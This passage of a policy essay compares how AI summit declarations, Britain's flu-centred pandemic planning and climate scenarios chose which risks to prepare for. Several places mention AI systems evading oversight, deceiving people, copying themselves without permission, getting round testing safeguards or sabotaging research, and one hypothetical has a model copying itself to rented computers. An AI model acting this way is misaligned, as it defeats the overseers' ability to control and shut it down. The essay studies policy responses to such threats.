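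Some donors also had biosecurity programmes before they connected them to AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for many years the largest charitable funder of AI safety, gave $16 million in 2017 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the successor to one of the centres that ran Dark Winter. When ChatGPT came out five years later, Open Philanthropy already employed people who understood pandemics and knew whom to fund. Such donors may be right about the danger, but their grants are weak evidence that an AI scenario moved money into biology, because much of the money was already there.

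### Money that serves several scenarios

Critics often measure crowding out by adding up the spending on each scenario. This works badly for spending that serves several scenarios, such as disease surveillance, which looks for outbreaks in hospital records, laboratory samples or sewage. The same equipment would detect a virus in sewage whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using a chatbot. The Cabinet Office says that its new lab will deal with a wide range of biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI". The OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity work also covers natural and AI-enabled outbreaks.

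Suppose the imaginary AI Risk Office spends 10 million on monitoring sewage. Suppose also, using invented odds, that each year the system has a 1 in 100 chance of catching a natural epidemic early and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching an engineered one. About 99% of its expected detections would then be natural epidemics, although the accounts would list the whole sum under AI. It would therefore be a mistake to read those accounts as showing 10 million taken away from ordinary disease. The AI scenario may even have raised money for ordinary disease that health officials couldn't have got otherwise.

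This is a good reply to people who say that fear of engineered pandemics takes money from preparing for natural ones, but a much weaker one to people worried about discrimination or fraud, because monitoring sewage helps with neither. Spending can also look more widely useful on paper than it is. The American list counted the capability for dealing with hazardous materials as useful in any disaster, but a town could build that capability by buying nerve-agent detectors it would never need. One official told GAO that he favoured equipment with everyday uses because it would otherwise end up "rotting on the shelf".

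The most direct evidence of crowding out would be rejected funding bids. If Britain's Treasury had turned down a plan to investigate biased hiring software in order to pay for the biosecurity lab, the evidence would be in its records, but finance ministries rarely publish the requests they refuse. Cuts to existing programmes, like those to the American fire departments, are easier to find, but looking only at cuts would leave out teams that never got a first grant.

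## What the AI summits named and what they agreed

Summit declarations are a good record of which AI dangers governments could agree to mention, because many governments have to accept the same words. Signing one is a much smaller commitment than funding a laboratory. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In November 2026 a smaller group of governments and companies signed another text, the Paris Call.

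### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government chose two categories of danger before the summit began. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed misuse, such as AI helping someone to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control.

In October the UK government published a broader discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which covered false information, disruption to jobs and bias as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control. It acknowledged that studies had not yet established whether AI gave would-be weapon makers more help than a web search, and that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely. The organisers were relying mostly on judgements about future models. That is reasonable when a technology is moving fast, but it made their choice of headline scenarios easy to dispute.

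The discussion paper described two ways of losing control. An AI system might work to increase its own influence, or people might hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer easily take them back. When ministers described the danger in Seoul seven months later, they included only AI systems that evade oversight and left out the slower handover of decisions, which resembles Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment.

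The EU and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Its section on frontier AI closely follows the scope Britain had published for the summit. It warns of "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But the negotiators went beyond that scope by adding disinformation and, in an earlier paragraph, calling for action on bias, privacy and fairness.

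A smaller group made the most practical agreement. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies planned to test the next generation of models before and after release. China was not in this group. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of the testing, and the countries at the summit backed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

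Governments carried out much of this. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and Bengio's team published full reports in 2025 and 2026. Governments did not adopt the bolder ideas at the time. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments presume some models dangerous until proven safe. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that a discussion group on loss of control raised a possible pause in some frontier development, although the group concluded that current models posed no existential risk.

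### Was the scope too narrow?

Critics objected to the summit's scope within hours of seeing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which feared the summit would overlook many other harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as alternative priorities.

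Some critics also disliked the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine traces "frontier AI" to a July 2023 OpenAI paper, and the Frontier Model Forum adopted similar wording that month. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that would let existing models escape regulation. This was a fair criticism of the Forum's definition, which covered only models that exceeded the best existing ones. Britain's definition covered models that "match or exceed" them, so it included the most advanced models of the day.

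The organisers had anticipated the complaint about scope. They said they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could deal with these better. They pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process.

This reply was strongest on human rights, because the Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which it opened for signature in 2024. The reply was weaker on domestic policy, because the main British example was a white paper that, as the law professor Lilian Edwards pointed out, made no regulatory changes.

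It also worked badly for poorer countries. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists nine countries at Bletchley that were outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership. Ukraine belonged to the Council of Europe, but the other eight, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, belonged to none of the four bodies Britain named. A Kenyan official who wanted to discuss biased lending software would have had to raise it elsewhere, perhaps at the UN.

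Vice President Kamala Harris made the broader case against the summit's scope in a speech in London on its first day. She described an old man losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Inside the summit, one of the eight discussion groups covered AI's effects on society and called them an existential threat to democracy and human rights. The summit therefore discussed these harms despite its scope, which had more effect on who attended. Most of the civil society groups that came to London were not invited to Bletchley and met separately at the British Library.

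### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed two of them, a general declaration and a plan for cooperation on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed the third, a longer statement.

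The ministers were more specific about catastrophe than anyone had been at Bletchley. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They left out cyberattacks, which had been in the Bletchley scope. In the same statement, they asked developers to consider their energy use and called for retraining workers.

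Sixteen companies made separate commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable", and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model. Governments set the deadline and the outline of the frameworks, but the commitments did not specify which risks were severe, so the choice of scenarios was left to the companies.

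Several companies published frameworks by or around the deadline, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The plan for scientific cooperation also produced results. Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* describes a planned meeting of national safety institutes in San Francisco, which was held in November 2024, and South Korea's promise to create its own institute, which it kept.

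The ministers made less progress on their own thresholds. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The Paris statement contained no thresholds and did not mention the plan. China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company commitments.

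### Paris, February 2025

France called its event the AI Action Summit and made public benefit the main subject. The summit's statement promotes wider access to AI, open models, good jobs, environmental sustainability and competition between companies (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It endorses "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and praises the two earlier summits, but does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The only specific danger mentioned in its paragraph on trust and safety is to "information integrity".

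The practical results matched these themes. The founders launched a platform for public-interest AI projects. The signatories supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work and welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The French government's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that a separate environmental coalition started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies.

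Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that China signed and the United States and Britain did not. The two countries seem to have refused for different reasons. The American refusal fits Vance's speech at the summit, in which he attacked talk of safety. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, so Britain's official objection was in effect that France had moved too far from the subjects of Bletchley.

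### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the Indian summit's focus on development with earlier summits' focus on frontier risks. The contrast is fair for Bletchley and Seoul, but the article also applies it to Paris, where the summit statement had already left those risks out.

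The declaration has seven themes, which India called "chakras". *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists them as access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills development, and resilience and efficiency, including energy use. Only the theme of secure and trusted systems covers safety, and the text under it treats security mainly as a way to build trust in AI. It mentions no pathogen, cyberattack or escaped system. The signatories took note of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing tools and practices, but accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

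The New Delhi declaration was easy to sign because its principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*) and it emphasises respect for national sovereignty (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). It was endorsed by 89 countries and the EU (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*, 2026). This time the United States, Britain and China all agreed. Investors made much more concrete promises. India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments (NewsX, *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*).

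### The Paris Call, November 2026

The catastrophe scenarios returned within months. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), begins with recent events, including AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders also wanted countries to share incident reports, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

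On 9 November, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The text, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full, concentrates on misuse in "the cyber and CBRN domains" and on loss of control. The signatories promised to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish results that are not sensitive;
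- share information about serious cyber incidents, failures of AI control and other warning signs of serious harm;
- give whistleblowers a confidential way to report systemic risks.

Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes further than anything in the previous two summit declarations. The scenarios probably help to explain the details, since a shutdown mechanism is useful against a model that is out of control but doesn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by a working model.

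The promises are still loose. Companies need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was weak.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. By the next day, the Dutch government listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but its list of companies left out Japan's Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and China did not. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary joined the discussions.

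Dozens of countries signed a separate text on present harms at the same Paris Peace Forum, a declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). This resembles Britain's approach in 2023, when the organisers referred other harms to other bodies, except that France provided the separate declaration itself.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The UN includes the countries missing from the Paris Call, so it could produce a broader agreement, but it would have to persuade rivals to accept the same overseer. Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in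 2027. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### The five texts side by side

The table compares the main declaration from each event, using the ministers' statement for Seoul because it is the most specific.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
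| Biological weapons | Biotechnology risks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Cybersecurity risks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Disinformation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jobs | No | Retraining | Yes | Skills | No |
| Inequality | Digital divide | Yes | Yes | Access to AI | No |
| Environmental cost | No | Yes | Yes | Energy use | No |
| Governments | 28 and the EU | 27 and the EU | 58, the EU and the African Union | 89 and the EU | 6, then 9 |
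| Main commitments | Research network; another summit | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Public-interest platform; observatories for jobs and energy | Voluntary principles; shared tools | Common evaluations; incident sharing; shutdown mechanisms |

None of the texts covers all seven subjects. The Seoul ministers' statement comes closest to combining the two agendas, since it covers biological weapons, loss of control, inequality and energy use. So a catastrophe scenario doesn't have to push other harms out of a declaration. The statement's commitments were uneven, though, because ministers set a date for work on severe risks but only encouraged companies to consider the environment.

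The two texts with the most signatories are the two that leave out every headline scenario. One explanation is that most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and care more about access to the technology. Another is that a large group can agree only on vague wording. Five texts are too few to tell whether these explanations or the hosts' preferences account for the pattern, but planners will probably have to choose between naming a specific scenario and getting a hundred signatures.

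### What came from the Bletchley scope

Bletchley's clearest effect was on when companies published their frameworks. The Seoul commitments made the Paris summit the deadline for them, and Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, so the deadline very likely played a part. Bletchley's scope explains much less about what the companies wrote, because the Seoul commitments let them choose which risks to cover. Anthropic had also published its first framework before Bletchley, so the idea did not begin there.

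The wording on severe risks can be traced too. Misuse and control appear in the scope, then in the Bletchley declaration, and in more detail in the Seoul statement, which explicitly builds on Bletchley. But Biden's executive order, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, already mentioned similar dangers, and the companies' earlier promises to the White House mentioned weapons. Britain passed on a list already circulating in Washington and among the companies, and gave it international standing. That standing later mattered in Europe, where drafters of the EU's code favoured risks that international frameworks recognised.

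The two-part scope influenced the institutes less than their launch at Bletchley suggests. Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce that was already at work, and both the British and American institutes started with remits wider than the scope. Bengio's 2025 report also covered more than the scope did.

The Paris summit had a different theme from Britain's and different results. France emphasized the environment, and the summit launched an energy observatory and a coalition for sustainable AI. But a host chooses the theme and plans the announcements at the same time, so its existing plans could account for both. France may have already wanted those projects and designed a summit to launch them, just as Britain wanted a testing institute.

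### Why the headline changed

The headline themes of the French and Indian summits turned away from catastrophe, and the change of hosts explains this better than elections do. The Seoul texts of May 2024 already call the next event the "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title before Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024 and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. India, which helped to organise the Paris summit, then continued the move towards development at its own summit.

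Elections explain more about who signed. The Biden administration supported the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the Trump administration rejected the Paris one. But the Trump administration accepted the New Delhi declaration a year later, so it can't have opposed every broad statement about AI. That declaration's emphasis on voluntary measures and national sovereignty may have made it easier to accept.

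Britain's reasons are harder to work out. It objected that the 2025 Paris statement did too little about national security, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which did no more about weapons or loss of control. A wish to stay close to the United States would explain both decisions, but not why Britain signed the Paris Call without it.

Rivalry between states seems to have affected how the summits described risks more than which risks they named. CSIS noted that the discussion of cyberattacks at Bletchley was limited to criminals and other non-state actors, although the US government was also worried about Chinese hacking. This made agreement easier with China attending. The Seoul ministers likewise referred to non-state actors when they described biological and chemical weapons. A scenario about terrorists lets rival governments sign as potential victims, but it leaves out some of the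 best-funded and most skilled attackers.

Biology may have had another diplomatic advantage in the existing treaty that bans biological weapons. CSIS expected easy agreement because, it said, all the countries at Bletchley belonged to that treaty. Nearly all did, but Israel has never joined. Members could condemn AI help with such weapons without accepting a new principle. No comparable treaty bans states from hacking one another, which might be why the Seoul ministers included biological weapons in their statement but not cyberattacks, though nothing in the statement confirms this.

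None of this explains the Paris Call. Macron also hosted in February 2025, and the American president was the same, but the headline changed from public benefit to weapons, hacking and loss of control. Real incidents are the best explanation. The September leaders opened their call with recent AI misbehaviour, and the Paris Call cites that document as groundwork. Having fewer signatories probably made the change easier, since Macron needed six governments to agree on the day rather than 58.

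### What continued under other headlines

Much of the technical work went on after the summits changed subject. The safety institutes' network continued through the Paris and New Delhi summits under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call relies on it to make test results comparable between countries. Britain's renamed institute kept studying loss of control, and the companies kept revising the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

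These projects had staff, budgets or a named person in charge, so they didn't depend on the next host's interests. For the thresholds, the Seoul ministers set only an "ambition" and a date, and after that date passed, the next summit's statement didn't mention them. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call again promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, this time without a date.

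## Pandemic planning built on one disease

The AI summits began only in 2023, so nobody can yet say how well their scenarios prepared governments for a real disaster. Pandemic planners have already faced one. Britain spent more than a decade preparing for a severe influenza outbreak, but in 2020 a coronavirus arrived instead. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's official Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials did have a scenario for a new coronavirus, but they had assumed it would kill about 200 people.

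### Two scenarios with nothing in between

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Flu had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and planners in the 2000s were especially worried about H5N1 bird flu. They used the flu outbreaks of the twentieth century to work out a reasonable worst case, in which half the population has symptoms and 2.5% of those die.

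The register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases other than flu. Officials based it on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. The table gives the figures they assumed for Britain in each edition of the underlying risk assessment.

| Edition | Flu deaths | Flu cases | New disease deaths | New disease cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
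| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 edition, the flu pandemic scenario was 4,100 times as deadly as the other outbreak scenario, and there was no scenario between them. Covid-19's death toll fell between the two, with more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease recorded in the UK by June 2023, despite lockdowns and vaccines.

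In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that the committee could not say more about the likelihood or the impact. The department still based the low figure on SARS alone. Successive risk assessments also referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for this plan, the government didn't produce it, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

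### How the scenarios shaped preparation

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* explains how the flu scenario shaped the preparations. People usually fall ill two or three days after catching flu, so the virus would spread worldwide before governments could react. A vaccine would take at least four to six months. The planners concluded that they almost certainly could not contain the virus and could not count on local restrictions even to "buy time".

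If nobody can stop the spread, it makes sense to concentrate on treating the sick and keeping services running. The government stockpiled antiviral medicines, antibiotics and protective equipment. It told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks. It expected healthy people to carry on as normal and follow official advice voluntarily.

For a disease like SARS, officials assumed that tracing the contacts of a few patients would end the outbreak. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England set up four centres for patients with dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for testing and tracing, considered a few hundred cases a large outbreak.

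Neither scenario gave officials much reason to build a system for mass testing and tracing. It would have been futile against the flu they imagined and unnecessary against the new disease they imagined. Other measures suffered in a similar way:

| Measure | Plans for pandemic flu | Plans for a new disease | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and tracing | Early cases only | Small numbers | No system that could expand quickly |
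| Isolation | Voluntary | Specialist beds | No plan for mass quarantine |
| Border measures | Little benefit expected | Airport screening, as for Ebola | No framework for comparing the options |
| Lockdown | Strong presumption against compulsion | Not considered | No guidelines and no economic plan |

In 2016 officials rehearsed both scenarios separately. Exercise Alice, in February, began with three patients who had MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. They asked for a briefing paper on South Korea, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a plan to expand testing. The health department never assigned these tasks to anyone, and it did not complete the paper or the work on quarantine.

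In October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic over three days. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the outbreak, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. The exercise still showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe flu pandemic. By June 2020 officials had not finished acting on 14 of its 22 detailed lessons.

Planning around flu can't explain why Britain was unprepared for a flu pandemic. Ministers who discussed Cygnus in February 2017 asked officials to plan for several kinds of pandemic and to consider "more radical measures" against transmission. The board responsible for the follow-up work left both out of its plan. It then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the EU without a deal.

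The evidence of crowding out is unusually good here because the Inquiry could compel departments to hand over their papers. Those papers show that officials paused pandemic work to free staff for the EU exit. But Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadlines even without the pause.

### The assumptions that did the damage

Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that choosing flu was a smaller error than believing nobody could prevent a pandemic's disastrous effects. He had an interest in blaming the strategy, though he had been responsible for it for about 18 months before the virus appeared.

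The two errors were connected, since planners thought containment was impossible partly because flu has a short incubation period. The original strain of Covid-19 took about five days on average to cause symptoms, which gave contact tracers more time. But a country can plan for flu without giving up on containment. New Zealand's 2017 influenza plan had phases called "keep it out" and "stamp it out". Hancock therefore seems right that believing containment was impossible did more damage than the choice of disease.

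Officials used different assumptions for their worst cases, which made the problem harder to see. They left the effect of countermeasures out of the flu figures because they could not predict it. For the 2019 new-disease scenario, however, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. A minister who compared 820,000 flu deaths with 200 from a new disease was comparing an uncontrolled outbreak with a controlled one, and the assessments did not always make this clear.

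Mengesha and colleagues blame the planners for failing to anticipate spread by people without symptoms. This is a fair criticism of using SARS as a model, since symptomless infection was not widespread in that outbreak. It is less fair to the flu strategy, in which the Department of Health warned that people with few or no symptoms might still pass on the virus. That warning probably changed little because the planners did not expect to contain flu anyway.

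### The Inquiry's remedy and the 2025 exercise

Hallett put reliance on a single scenario first among five flaws in Britain's risk assessments. She also found that officials had planned for the effects of a pandemic instead of preventing one, neglected vulnerable people, overlooked how one crisis can set off another, and failed to connect the risks to what the country could do.

She recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk and holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also wanted planners to give likelihood less weight, so they would prepare for some improbable disasters too.

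Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the risk assessments until August 2020, told the Inquiry that her team lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. That is a serious objection if every risk in a long register needs several scenarios, but even one more for pandemics might have helped. A scenario in which a coronavirus spread as widely as flu, with no vaccine or effective drug, would have made the lack of mass testing hard to miss.

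Before the Inquiry reported, officials wrote more general pandemic scenarios for the classified 2022 assessment. After the report, the UK Government set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience and reviewed the whole system.

In autumn 2025 the UK government ran Exercise Pegasus, which ministers called the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025). Every government department was due to take part. The three main days covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the harm, so participants could practise the early decisions that Cygnus had skipped. The exercise still used only one disease, but the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) says that the lessons will apply to other diseases and modes of transmission. That will depend on whether officials check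 which lessons would change if, say, the disease spread through water or insects.

The government planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026 and promised a report that winter. It replaced the 2011 flu strategy before the report was due, publishing a strategy for pandemics in general in March 2026, backed by about £1 billion for health protection, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. The trade magazine National Health Executive lists improved services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies, and a draft bill with legal options for different pathogens.

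These measures address the gap between the two old scenarios. However, the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)* describes the strategy as a way to rebuild readiness by 2030, not as "a plan for responding to a pandemic". Officials also had a list of improvements to make after Cygnus, and most were unfinished when they were needed.

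### The planners' defence and the South Korean comparison

Flu was a reasonable first choice. Hallett still considers it the biggest predictable disease risk, and before 2020 experts across the West did too. By 2011 SARS had killed fewer than 800 people worldwide and nobody had identified MERS, so a planner would have struggled to justify ranking coronaviruses above flu. Hallett accepts that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19, but she criticises officials for preparing for flu to the effective exclusion of everything else.

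Some of the flu preparations were useful. Officials had drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic, which gave them a starting point for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. The health department's top civil servant said that Britain never ran out of protective equipment nationally, though some places ran short. Ministers said that even the preparations for leaving the EU helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and built up stocks of critical medicines. But those preparations had also delayed the pandemic work.

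South Korea, by contrast, added isolation beds after a traveller returning from the Middle East started a large MERS outbreak in its hospitals in 2015. It also organised a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used these beds and laboratories to find and isolate people with Covid-19 early. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing within days and restricted travel.

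These examples are good evidence that Britain could have prepared better with what was known at the time, but weaker evidence that a different scenario in the British register would have made it do so. South Koreans had lived through an outbreak, which can change what voters will pay for and which restrictions they will accept. British officials rehearsed much the same scenario in Exercise Alice and even asked for a paper on South Korea, but they took little action afterwards. Imagining an outbreak evidently didn't motivate them as much as living through one had motivated the South Koreans.

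We also can't estimate from the comparison how many lives different preparations would have saved in Britain, because countries differed in their travel links, when the virus arrived and what their leaders decided during the first weeks.

### From named diseases to families

The World Health Organization (WHO) had warned about coronaviruses. Its 2018 list of diseases in urgent need of research included SARS, MERS and an unknown "Disease X". It left out flu, for which vaccines already existed. But a short list can miss the next threat, and researchers may neglect anything that isn't on it.

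WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (July 2024) took a broader approach. More than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. An expert group for each family judged whether any member could cause an international emergency and proposed prototypes, which are pathogens that can represent their relatives in research. "Pathogen X" now stands for an unknown member of any family.

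The WHO wants basic research on all pathogen families, and vaccines, drugs and tests for both known threats and prototype pathogens. Studying families that seem harmless reduces the chance of overlooking a dangerous pathogen, according to VaccineNation's *WHO and CEPI call for broader pandemic research approach*.

Research on a prototype virus can help with its relatives because viruses in the same family often enter cells in similar ways. Scientists use the prototype to learn which part of the virus a vaccine should target, how to stabilize it and how to measure whether the vaccine works. When a relative appears, they put its genetic sequence into the existing design. Scientists studying MERS, for example, had found a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape it has before it enters a cell. Several Covid-19 vaccines used the same method.

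But related viruses can differ greatly in how easily they spread and how many people they kill. Some coronaviruses cause colds, while MERS has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. A prototype may help scientists design a vaccine, but hospitals can't use it to work out how many beds to prepare. The method also fails for some viruses. Decades of research on HIV itself had produced no licensed vaccine by the time Covid-19 appeared.

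Even when the research transfers well, developers still have to test and manufacture the product. Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so however good the earlier research was, the country would have needed testing, contact tracing and isolation in the meantime. The choice of prototypes will also need updating. In Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn*, the immunologist Neelika Malavige says that scientists should regularly revisit such lists to keep up with changes in deforestation, travel and the climate.

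### What carries over to AI

British planners could take their flu figures from a century of outbreaks. Cyberattacks also have a record, though AI may make it a poor guide to future attacks. Officials have no series of past disasters from which to estimate how often loss of control will happen or how many people it will kill, and nobody has yet caused a pandemic with AI's help. An official who puts either of the last two scenarios first can't defend the choice by pointing to past events, as the flu planners can.

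Past events can also lead officials to underestimate future ones. SARS killed only 774 people, and officials took this as a guide to the next coronavirus. They could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that a future loss of control would be no worse than the security incidents of 2026.

Prototype pathogens have no close equivalent in AI. Coronaviruses resemble one another because they share ancestors, so research on one can help in preparing for another. An AI-assisted pandemic and a loss of control over AI both involve AI, but a filter on biology questions won't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research.

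Hammond told the Inquiry that government had spent more time and resources on malicious threats than on natural hazards and accidents, perhaps because threats seem more alarming and easier to prevent. This bias could carry over more easily to AI policy. Officials who shared it would prefer scenarios involving a terrorist or a criminal to those involving an unintended loss of control.

Mengesha and colleagues use the British flu plan as a warning against preparing for only a few predicted AI threats. The example only partly supports their argument. Scientists had recognised the danger of coronaviruses before 2020. Britain had not finished preparing even for the pandemic it did predict, and considering more scenarios would not have fixed its staff shortage.

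They are more persuasive about what a government could do without a forecast. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented ones. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and who has the legal power to shut the computers down, all without estimating the odds of this happening. They would also have to decide whether to assume a shutdown would work. If they assume it always will, they may prepare only for a small incident, as Britain did with SARS, and if they assume it never will, they may prepare only to cope with the damage, as Britain did with flu.

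## Climate planning and the highest-emissions scenario

Britain's pandemic planners had no scenario between a mild one and a terrible one. Climate researchers have avoided that problem by using sets of scenarios since 1990, but for about a decade many of them mistakenly described the most extreme one, RCP8.5, as the world's likely future. Climate modellers dropped its successor in April 2026, and opponents of climate policy used the decision to attack the whole field.

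### From coal to sea walls

A climate scenario starts with assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and land use. Researchers put these into integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system, to project future emissions. The emissions change the Earth's energy balance by an amount called radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre. Climate models use this forcing to project temperatures, rainfall and sea levels. Other researchers use those results to estimate flooding or crop losses, and a city might use a flooding study to decide how high to build a sea wall.

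An engineer who designs a flood wall may never see the assumption about coal that the calculations started from. Producing the climate projections is also slow. According to *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), the previous round took from 2015 to 2020 to get from emissions data to finished climate runs, by which time several of the projected years had already passed. Climate models also need so much computing power that modelling groups can run only a handful of the thousands of published scenarios.

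### Scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) explains that the report emphasised four of them so that nobody would assume a middle one was the most likely.

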